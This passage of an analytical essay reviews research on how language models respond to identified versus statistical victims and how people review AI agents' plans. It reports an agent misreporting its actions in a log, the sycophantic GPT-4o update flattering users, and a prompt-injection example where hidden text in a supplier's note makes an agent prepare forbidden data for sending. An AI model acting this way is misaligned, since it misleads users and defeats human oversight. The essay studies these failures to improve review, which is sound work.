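Results also varied within some models. Raiyan ran each test at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. At 0 the model nearly always picks the most likely word, and at 0.7 its answers can vary more.

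| Model | Gift to the child | Gift to statistical victims | *d* overall | *d* at temperature 0 | *d* at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
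| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

GPT-5.2 favoured the child at one temperature and the statistical victims at the other, and GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse. Kimi K2.5 showed the largest effect, but that figure comes from only 35 answers. At the higher temperature it always gave $5 to the child and $3 to the statistical victims, so *d* cannot be calculated there. It is therefore risky to call any one model biased or unbiased based on its overall *d*.

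### How much the average can support

The figure of 0.223 seems to come from only about half of the experiment's 3,726 trials. An appendix covering all of them gives average gifts to the child of $3.62 at the lower temperature and $3.52 at the higher one, so the overall average can't be $4.06. The published *p*-value also fits about 1,850 trials, roughly the number behind the results for individual models. Over the full set, the appendix implies a gap of about 17 cents and a *d* of about 0.13. That effect size is close to the human average before Maier and colleagues corrected it for publication bias, which left almost no effect.

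A large number of trials is also less informative with models than with people, because the same model gives every answer. At the higher temperature, every model with a full set of 100 answers has averages that are exact multiples of 20 cents. This would happen if each of the five versions of an appeal got the same answer in all ten runs. If so, GPT-5.2's *d* of −1.57 is based on only five answers about children and five about statistics, each repeated ten times.

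Treating each model as one participant is safer. The average gap across the 16 models is then 30 cents, with a *p*-value of about .15. A small version of LLaMA 3 often failed to produce a usable answer, and excluding it raises the gap to 43 cents and lowers the *p*-value to about .02. This is some evidence that models favour the child on average, but it is far weaker than Raiyan's *p*-value of 0.000002 suggests.

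The $5 limit is a problem here too. When Raiyan left out the two models that always gave everything, the overall *d* rose to 0.265. The limit can also inflate *d*, because a model that always gives $5 has no spread in its answers. In a later experiment this produced a *d* of 6.37 for LLaMA 3 70B Instruct, which is not evidence of an enormous preference.

The numbers offered as options may also affect the answers. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) examines how the scores that models assign to texts depend on the rating scale, and reports that more reasoning can make open models less sensitive to the scale. Raiyan used the same six options throughout, so nobody knows whether a budget of $50 or $5,000 would have given the same result.

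### A name, or a sicker child?

The models received the same mixed comparison as the people who read about Rokia. Raiyan's largest gaps come from an experiment in which the two appeals were even less alike. The child weighed as little as 28 pounds and was in danger of dying, while the statistics were mostly about children living in poverty or without proper health care. The effect size (*d*) was 1.26 for an American child, 1.14 for a Moldovan and 0.99 for a Malian. A preference for the more urgent case could explain much of these gaps.

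Another experiment came closer to testing identity alone. It began with a bare description of someone in need and added details in stages. Adding that the child was seven years old raised the average gift by 38 cents. Adding her name, along with her sex and home town, then lowered it to $3.27, and only a full life story brought it back up to $3.62. Raiyan suggests that a few dry details make a person look like a data point. He also concedes that age and sex may make her seem more vulnerable as well as more identifiable. The life story also does more than identify her, since it mentions her weight and the younger brother she used to play with.

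### What happens when models reason first

Chain-of-thought prompting, the common practice of telling a model to work through a problem step by step before answering, improves answers to many mathematical problems. Raiyan expected it to shrink the gap between the child and the statistical victims, as answering arithmetic questions had seemed to do in people.

| What the model had to think about first | Gift to the child | Gift to statistical victims | *d* |
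|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| The situation, the donation's impact and its best use | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
| The victims' feelings and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Lives saved per dollar and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning widened the gap. Raiyan suggests that a model that begins with a sympathetic sentence goes on to write more of them, each building on the last. He acknowledges that this is a guess, because he did not analyse the reasoning the models produced.

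A simpler possible explanation is that the models were responding to the information in the letters about what the money would do, and the child's identity may have had little to do with it. The ordinary prompt included an instruction to consider "the impact of your donation", and only the child's letter describes a definite impact. A model that follows the instruction carefully would conclude that $5 might change one girl's life but would make no noticeable difference to a famine.

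Reasoning about lives saved per dollar removed the gap by raising gifts to the statistical victims by 40 cents and gifts to the child by 15. The instruction named the goal of maximising total welfare, so the result partly reflects models following instructions. In another experiment, Raiyan gave models a general instruction, telling them that favouring identified victims is irrational and that they should put resources "where they can do the most good", but a *d* of 0.27 remained.

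Teaching the models about the effect widened the gap between gifts to the child and gifts to the statistical victims from 36 cents to 54. The models received nearly the same lesson as Small and colleagues' participants. It left gifts to the child unchanged and lowered gifts to the statistical victims by 18 cents. This is nearly the opposite of the human result, in which people who had the lesson gave less to Rokia, though Raiyan calls it a close replication. When a follow-up question named the effect, the models described it correctly nearly 95 per cent of the time, so they did not lack information about it.

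Raiyan's table of remedies obscures this. It is meant to show how far each remedy lowers *d*, but only the rows for the reasoning prompts can be read this way. For the lesson, it lists a fall from 0.35 to 0.19, but 0.19 is the size of the drop in gifts to the statistical victims, which *widened* the gap. The entry for arithmetic questions compares them with questions about feelings, because every group of models was asked questions.

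### One child, eight children, three million

Raiyan also varied the number of children facing hunger in Mali. The average gift fell by 28 per cent, from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, but the elasticity across that range was only about −0.02. The number of victims accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in gifts.

He calls this psychophysical numbing, but gifts that fall as the number of victims rises would be compassion fade. Even that label may be too strong. The text for one victim gives her name and age ("A child named Amara, aged 6"), while the texts for larger numbers do not, so part of the fall may come from no longer describing an individual child.

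Raiyan thinks a rational donor should give more as the number of children grows, ideally in proportion. But a model with only $5 couldn't do this if it gave $3.29 for one child, because it would have to give about $33 for ten.

The models did not show the singularity effect. A full description raised the gift to one sick child from $3.33 to $3.59, and the gift to eight from $3.13 to $3.59. People in the large replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment had likewise offered about as much for one child as for eight. The models' ratings of their own distress rose and fell with their donations, as the emotional explanation predicts. However, each model gave its donation before its ratings in the same answer, so it may have chosen ratings that were consistent with the donation.

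When models could divide the $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the food crisis, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. Raiyan concludes that seeing both causes halves the effect, from a *d* of 0.14 to 0.07, but the 0.07 comes from comparing the joint answers with answers about Rokia alone. The split of the money compares the two causes directly, and it favours Rokia by nearly two to one. The models did worse than Kogut and Ritov's students, who no longer favoured a single child once they could see the others, although the students were comparing a child with other children rather than with a general fund.

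### Did preference training cause it?

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers then train it to follow instructions, often by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Raiyan argues that this preference training amplifies the identifiable victim effect, perhaps because raters like warm, sympathetic replies.

Only two of his comparisons set a base model against its trained version, and both use LLaMA 3, a family of models from Meta. In the smaller pair, the trained model gave $5 to everyone and the base model produced few usable answers, so the pair can't be used to measure the effect of training. In the larger pair, *d* rose from 0.47 before the extra training to 1.38 after it, mostly because the trained model's answers varied less. The gap in donations grew only from 86 to 99 cents. The trained model always gave the child $5, so the limit may have hidden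 a larger preference, but the data can't show whether it did.

As Raiyan accepts, even a clear difference would not show that preference training was the cause, because the trained versions differ from the base models in other ways too. He also cites the contrast between GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, but that compares two model sizes, and the larger model's result changed direction with the temperature.

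There is better evidence that further training can distort moral judgment, but it concerns a different bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, tested four models and 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems that pitted self-interest against the common good. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the moral dilemmas, the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might help more people. They also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

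The same team then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat had both biases, while the base version and one tuned on data from psychology experiments had neither. This comparison is cleaner than Raiyan's because the base model gave usable answers. But it again involved a single family of models, and it did not test responses to identified victims or large numbers. A preference for inaction might matter as much to someone who asks a model for advice on a plan, since it could make every harm look like a reason to stop.

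No one seems to have published tests of the identifiable victim effect on the models released since both studies. Models from the same period already showed effects in opposite directions, so newer models could easily show either.

### The size of an outcome, alone and in a list

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested whether models respond to the size of an outcome at all by having them rate, from −50 to 50, how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12. Nine trained models, shown one amount at a time, gave ratings with elasticities between 0.01 and 0.37. Multiplying the stake by 60 therefore made the reported feeling between 1.04 and about 4.5 times as strong.

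When two of the models also rated all the amounts in one list, their elasticities rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is almost proportional. One of the two was Kimi K2.5, which had the largest overall effect in Raiyan's first experiment. When the models saw one amount at a time but could look back at their earlier ratings, the results fell in between. A second study, about gains and losses on shares, found the same pattern. Side-by-side displays also helped Toma and Bell's officials, though much less. A model that sees the whole list can use arithmetic to spread its ratings evenly along the scale, without concern for anyone.

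The models' ratings also predicted their choices poorly. Given a choice between a gamble and a sure sum, five of the nine models took the gamble at least 94 per cent of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10 per cent of the time when it was worth less. A model can therefore give nearly the same feeling rating to £1 and £10 and still choose sensibly between them.

All of this evidence concerns money, and models might rate deaths or injuries differently. The older evidence on lives comes from direct choices. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave four models dilemmas about self-driving cars and found that they broadly shared the human preference for saving more lives. But Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that such results can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and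 "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold.

Tests that use familiar material can also mislead. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that four older models matched people's judgments of 30 published moral scenarios, but their ratings barely moved when small rewordings changed the meaning. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightly convicted prisoners than of wrongly convicted ones, while the models rated the two nearly the same. Raiyan took Rokia's letter almost word for word from a famous experiment, so some of the answers may reflect text about that experiment in the models' training data. A plan for a billing system would not prompt the same associations.

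### Giving money and writing a summary

In all these experiments, a model judged information it had been given. Raiyan's experiments, for example, always included the famine figures and measured only how many dollars the model would give in response. Summarising a long plan is a different task because the model decides what the reader will see, and it could leave out a harm to a million customers altogether.

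We can't infer which harms a model would emphasize in a summary from its preference for the child in a donation task. A model that gives generously to Rokia might still open its summary with the largest total, because business reports usually open that way. GPT-5.2, which gave more to the statistical victims, might leave out a dispersed harm because the plan doesn't state the total. To calculate it, the model would have to find the one-dollar charge, notice that it applies to a million accounts and multiply.

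Some evidence suggests that a detail in the text can change a model's choice. In one scenario in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), models had to decide whether to ban a controversial social media user to prevent harm. Adding a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety" completely reversed the choices of some models in the GPT-4 and Claude series. Spelling out the consequences also reversed the choices of some larger commercial models, while people's choices shifted only moderately. If one model writes a summary and another screens it, a few words about one customer's distress, or a sentence on the total loss, might determine the result.

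Models may also rate a victim's character too highly. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), five models judged the character of Lucia, a student who lends a classmate her iPad. When the classmate broke it, the models rated Lucia 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale, compared with a rise of 0.5 points among people, although the damage was not evidence about her character. The study collected only ten answers per model for each story, and it measured ratings, so it does not show whether models would describe victims more favourably in their own words.

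A direct test of omissions would use plans whose harms the researchers already know. Some plans would include a $10,000 loss to one customer, others a $1 loss to each of a million customers, and others both. The researchers would vary whether the single customer is named and whether the plan states the total loss, then ask models for summaries of a fixed length. They could record how often and how early each harm appears, and whether the summary gives the total loss or only the loss per person. Plans that name no victims would show whether a model omits dispersed harms because they are dispersed or only because they appear in a table late in the plan.

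## A person approving an AI agent's plan

Many AI agents ask a person for approval before they make a payment, send a file or change customers' bills. If the plan is long, the reviewer will often read only a summary, which the agent may have written itself.

A harm can drop out of the decision at three points. The summary may not list it. If it does, the reviewer may not notice the harm, perhaps because it comes in the ninth line or because they don't work out that a one-dollar charge applies to a million accounts. A reviewer who notices the harm may still give it little weight.

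The classic experiments test only the last of these. Experimenters told donors how many people were hungry and told shoppers how many birds would die. Nobody had to find the harm in a document, so the experiments can't show that reviewers overlook dispersed harms. Someone who feels little about a million small losses would plausibly also skim past them, but this is an inference from how people weigh harms to how they read.

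These cases call for different remedies. Printing the total loss in bold may help a reviewer who would otherwise have missed it. It may do little for a reviewer who saw the loss but thought a dollar per person was unimportant, and it is impossible if the agent never worked out the total.

### What people catch and what they miss

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people work with an agent on six everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking a flight and paying off a credit card. The agent wrote a plan in numbered steps, then carried it out in a simulation. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans. The others could not, but they said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

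Among the people who couldn't edit, an average of about 87 per cent trusted the sound plans, and about the same share trusted the flawed ones. Some of the trust in flawed plans was reasonable, because the agent often got the right result from them. Left alone, it completed the credit-card task correctly 78 per cent of the time. But the plan for exchanging currency never worked unless someone changed it, because it put the two required transactions into a single step and the agent could carry out only one action per step. About 84 per cent of people trusted this plan, even though a tutorial had explained the rule.

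Editing the plans did not make people's trust more accurate. It raised the success rate for the currency task from zero to between 10 and 13 per cent, but made the three sound plans slightly worse. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model whose mistakes probably differ from those of current agents, and participants had no money at stake beyond a small bonus. The study also measured trust rather than approval.

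In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each approve or refuse 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests would have broken an instruction from the user. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only the summary totals from some invoices. Text hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file has an innocent name, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

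Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact file, tool and recipient as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

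Comparing the first three screens mainly tests the effect of listing, because each screen gives the reviewer more of the evidence. Volunteers with the full log approved 39 of 120 forbidden requests, compared with 66 for those with the short description. The last screen adds no facts and only connects the existing ones, by stating that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. Any further improvement should therefore come mostly from noticing, since the user had already ruled the action out and reviewers had little left to weigh.

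That improvement is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. Volunteers approved ten fewer forbidden requests than with the log, but after adjustment, the data are compatible with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer such approvals to 4 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each screen.

Some mistakes are easier to understand from watching people work. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, observed 12 employees of a technology company using an agent that operates a web browser. The participants went wrong at all three points:

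- **Listing:** The agent's log for a takeaway order claimed that it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two.
- **Noticing:** Participants asked whether annual passes to an aquarium would save a family money. In six of the 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate. Only three of the six participants noticed.
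- **Weighing:** One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", and decided to trust it anyway.

In a second study, 12 people judged whether an agent's finished answers were correct. They caught 9 of 23 wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 12 of 23 with a short text linked to the evidence, and 15 of 23 with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The ranking may not hold, because these numbers are small and each format came with different tasks. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is worrying for anyone who approves plans, because a plan describes a process.

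Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their judgments were not clearly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Which consequences people raise themselves

If a summary leaves out a harm, the reviewer has to think of it. The closest evidence on which harms people think of comes from reviews of research proposals. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which covered 41 proposals for AI research. American universities had boards to protect people who take part in studies, but federal guidance tells the boards not to consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. Stanford's researchers therefore had to write a statement about their project's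 risks to society, and a panel of academics from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science commented on it. The researchers received no money until the review was complete.

The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people in the research, harmful uses of the technology, and who was represented in the data. None of these concerns is about a named victim or a small harm to everyone. This might suggest that experts think of vulnerable groups and forget about thinly spread harm.

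However, the panel was prompted. The form included questions for researchers about marginalised groups and about who was missing from the data, and the panel members had instructions to focus on the form's questions. Bernstein and colleagues also don't report how many of the projects could have caused a dispersed harm, so we can't tell whether the panel missed any.

In their own statements, several researchers described risks to participants in their laboratories, such as injury from an assistive robot, although the form was about society. Others named a wider risk and then argued that it was unlikely. One possible reason, according to the 2021 paper *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, is that funders' criteria mostly concern benefits, which gives applicants little incentive to mention harms. An agent whose training rewards finished tasks might also leave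 harms out of its summaries, though this is a guess.

AI conferences have since introduced their own ethics reviews. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and the organisers of ICLR screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. But a flag shows only that someone was worried, and gives no information about harms that nobody flagged.

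### One shop and two million residents

Suppose a parcel company's AI agent proposes new delivery routes for a city. The vans would block the only entrance to Hill Street Bakery, forcing the bakery to close. They would also slow traffic, delaying each of two million residents by three minutes a week, a total of 100,000 hours.

If an hour of a resident's time is worth $10 (an invented figure), the delay costs $52 million a year, far more than a bakery earns. The delay recurs every week, so each resident loses more than two and a half hours in a year. That total is harder to dismiss than a single delay of three minutes, which someone who accepts limited aggregation may consider too little to count against a person's livelihood.

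The agent could describe the same plan in several ways:

| Version | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Cost per person | Hill Street Bakery will close. Residents will spend three more minutes a week in traffic. |
| Total cost | Hill Street Bakery will close. Residents will spend 100,000 more hours a week in traffic. |
| Beside an alternative | Plan A: one shop closes and residents lose 100,000 hours a week. Plan B: two shops close and residents lose 20,000 hours a week. |

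If the summary gives the time lost per resident, the bakery will probably dominate the decision. Participants in the Munich experiments gave forty payers little more weight than one, and a reviewer who pictures one typical resident sees a loss of three minutes. This version also omits the number of residents, so the reviewer has to supply it. Naming the bakery probably makes little difference, since the large replications found almost no effect of identifying a victim. The loss of someone's business stands out, and the reviewer would be right to take it seriously even if the summary said only "a bakery".

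Stating the total should lead reviewers to give the residents more weight, but perhaps not much more. The Munich students saw what their choices would leave for the whole group, and the group's size still barely affected them. Few reviewers know whether 100,000 hours is a lot for a city, just as few shoppers know whether 2,000 ducks is a lot, so 10,000 hours might produce nearly the same reaction. The total may help reviewers notice the harm more than it helps them weigh it, because a six-figure number is harder to skim past than "three more minutes". No experiment described so far tests this.

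The evidence is better for showing the reviewer an alternative plan. Officials and members of the public responded more to a programme's impact when they saw two versions of it together. A reviewer who sees both plans can tell that Plan A saves one shop but takes 80,000 hours a week from residents, and may well choose Plan B. But the officials were better at telling which version was stronger than at judging by how much, so a reviewer might react in much the same way if the difference were only 8,000 hours.

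The result also depends on which alternative the plan is compared with. If Plan B closed one shop and took up 300,000 hours of residents' time, Plan A would look mild by comparison. Whoever chooses the alternative has a good deal of influence over the decision, so the agent should not choose it alone.

### Haste, trust and poor measures

Most bad approvals may have little to do with how weakly people respond to the number of victims. People in the plan-review studies missed a skipped transaction, a guessed ticket price and a file of raw invoices, and none of these mistakes depended on how many people would be harmed. If a reviewer overlooks a three-minute delay for two million residents, the simplest explanation is that reviewers miss many kinds of problems in plans.

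Haste may be one reason volunteers approved forbidden requests. Those who saw only a short description took a median of 16 seconds to decide, and they approved more than half of the forbidden requests. But they also had the least information, and the volunteers who saw the combined consequence approved no more forbidden requests than those who saw the log, even though they decided faster, so speed alone can't explain the differences. Trust in the system may matter more, since the participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed ones as readily as sound ones.

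These explanations lead to different predictions. If haste or trust is the problem, reviewers should overlook the bakery about as often as the residents when the two lines are equally prominent, and more time or suspicion should help them notice both. If reviewers respond weakly to numbers, they will remember the two million residents when asked, but will have given them little weight.

Poor measures can also lead a careful reviewer to approve a harmful change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it excessively agreeable, or sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought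 that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It relied on the users' reactions and released the update, then began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

OpenAI was judging a model rather than an agent's plan, but the harm got past its review in much the same way. No test checked for the harm, and the testers noticed only part of it. The company then gave their impressions less weight than the data from users.

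OpenAI trusted figures from many users over the impressions of a few experts, so its decision is hard to explain as a preference for vivid cases over statistics. The figures measured the wrong thing. Users often like agreeable answers, so their ratings could improve as the model became more sycophantic. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and it used similar ratings, among other measures, to judge trial versions. The same kind of data may therefore have helped cause the problem and then made it harder to notice.

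A small trial is also poor at detecting rare but serious harm. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the update, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Suppose an update would lead one user in 100,000 to make a disastrous decision, and the company first tests it on 10,000 users. The trial has only about a 10 per cent chance of including even one such person, while an audience of 500 million would include about 5,000.

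OpenAI's explanation deserves some caution because the company is describing its own mistake, and a gap in the tests is a more comfortable explanation than a hurry to release. But OpenAI also admits that experts had doubts and that managers overruled them, which a company that only wanted to protect itself might have left out.

### What might help

The best-supported remedy is to show reviewers more of what the agent has done. Hossain and colleagues' screens took their facts from a separate record of the agent's actions, so the agent couldn't leave out a step or describe it misleadingly. Such a record would show that a billing change affects a million accounts, but not that delivery vans slow a city's traffic, because that happens outside the computer system.

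A fixed set of questions could help people think of such effects. Stanford's form had separate questions about society as a whole, groups within it and the rest of the world. After early applicants played down the risks they had named, the organisers also required applicants to explain what they would do about each one. In a survey, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design, and in interviews researchers asked for more guidance of this kind. These are opinions, and nobody responded from a third of the projects, but adding similar questions to an agent's summary would take little effort.

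There is less evidence for making reviewers answer questions about a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. One plan contained a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step and one had irrelevant steps. Before their final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind the plan, a second had to say what would happen if its most important step failed or changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

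People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered the what-if question, but not reliably less often than people who had no question. Those who finished with the assumptions question may also have been more patient. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the conditions in turn, but only 45 finished with the assumptions question, compared with 60 who had no question.

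A second analysis in the paper seems to show that the assumptions question made people less accurate than having no question. But the same analysis shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, whereas the raw results show them doing worse. This could happen if the analysis counted wrong answers as right ones, in which case the question helped. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence for whether the question helps or hurts.

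A more basic problem is that a total doesn't show who is hurt. The 100,000 hours could be three minutes for each of two million residents, or five hours a week for each of 20,000 night workers whose bus can no longer get through, with no delay for anyone else. In the second case, a small average would hide serious losses, as with the customers who missed a rent payment.

Stanford's panel noticed a similar danger in a proposal for AI tutors. If the program learned to keep as many students as possible engaged, it might concentrate on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those most at risk of dropping out. Its overall results could look good for that reason. A summary should therefore give the number of people affected and the loss to the worst-hit group along with the total. It should also show how uncertain the total is. If the delay could be anywhere from one to five minutes, the residents'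 loss is between 33,000 and 167,000 hours, and reporting it as "100,000 hours" would overstate the precision of the estimate.

Volunteers who saw the combined consequence on the screen also refused more of the harmless requests, 14 per cent compared with 8 per cent for those who saw only a short description. Half of the requests in that study were forbidden, which would be extraordinary in an office. If only one in a hundred were forbidden and the volunteers' error rates stayed the same, then out of 1,000 requests reviewers would stop seven or eight of the ten forbidden ones and refuse about 140 harmless ones. Few offices would tolerate this for long, and reviewers who almost never saw a bad request would probably start to approve everything.

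It makes sense to save the most demanding reviews for plans that affect many people or are hard to undo. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier version of its model. A parcel company can change its routes back after a month, but the bakery may never reopen. For the traffic delay, a trial on a few routes could be more useful than a better summary, if someone measures journey times. Waiting for complaints would not work well, because few people complain about a three-minute delay.

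### How to test noticing

An experiment on noticing could borrow a method from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Its participants dealt with 18 actions by an agent, seven of which went beyond what the task required. At the end, they saw a list of the actions the agent had carried out and marked each one as fine, not what they wanted, or not sure. This helps separate the actions people were content with from the ones they failed to notice.

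In the new experiment, people who approve plans at work would read a series of one-page summaries and accept or reject each plan. Most of the plans would be harmless. One would contain a harm, described in a line of the same length and in the same place for every reviewer. For some reviewers the line would describe the bakery's closure, and for others the residents' delay. Because the researchers would write the summaries, every harm would be listed, and reviewers could differ only in whether they noticed it and how much weight they gave it.

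As soon as a reviewer has decided on that plan, the summary disappears and a question asks who would be worse off and by how much. The reviewer then sees the line again, rates how bad the harm is, and may change the decision. The researchers can ask only once per person, because the question would make anyone look for harms in the next summary. For reviewers who first approved the plan, the answers would point to different problems:

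| Does the reviewer mention the harm? | After seeing the line again | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | Rejects the plan | The reviewer hadn't noticed the harm |
| No | Still approves | The reviewer hadn't noticed it, and noticing would have made no difference |
| Yes | Still approves | The reviewer noticed it and thought the plan worth approving anyway |

These answers would be imperfect, since people forget what they have read and like to stand by their decisions. Another group of reviewers should therefore see the harm described in a box above the approval button from the start. If they reject the plan much more often than the others, many of the others probably missed the harm. Giving half of the reviewers a tight time limit would show how much haste contributes to missing it.

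If 50 per cent of reviewers notice the harm in one version and 60 per cent in another, detecting that difference takes nearly 400 people per version. It would be sensible to test the bakery and residents versions first, and to compare totals and alternatives only if the results for those two differ.

Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because losing a business is far worse for one person than losing three minutes. Another version should therefore describe a single resident who will spend three more minutes a week in traffic. If reviewers overlook that line as often as the line about two million residents, they are skipping small individual losses regardless of how many people are affected.
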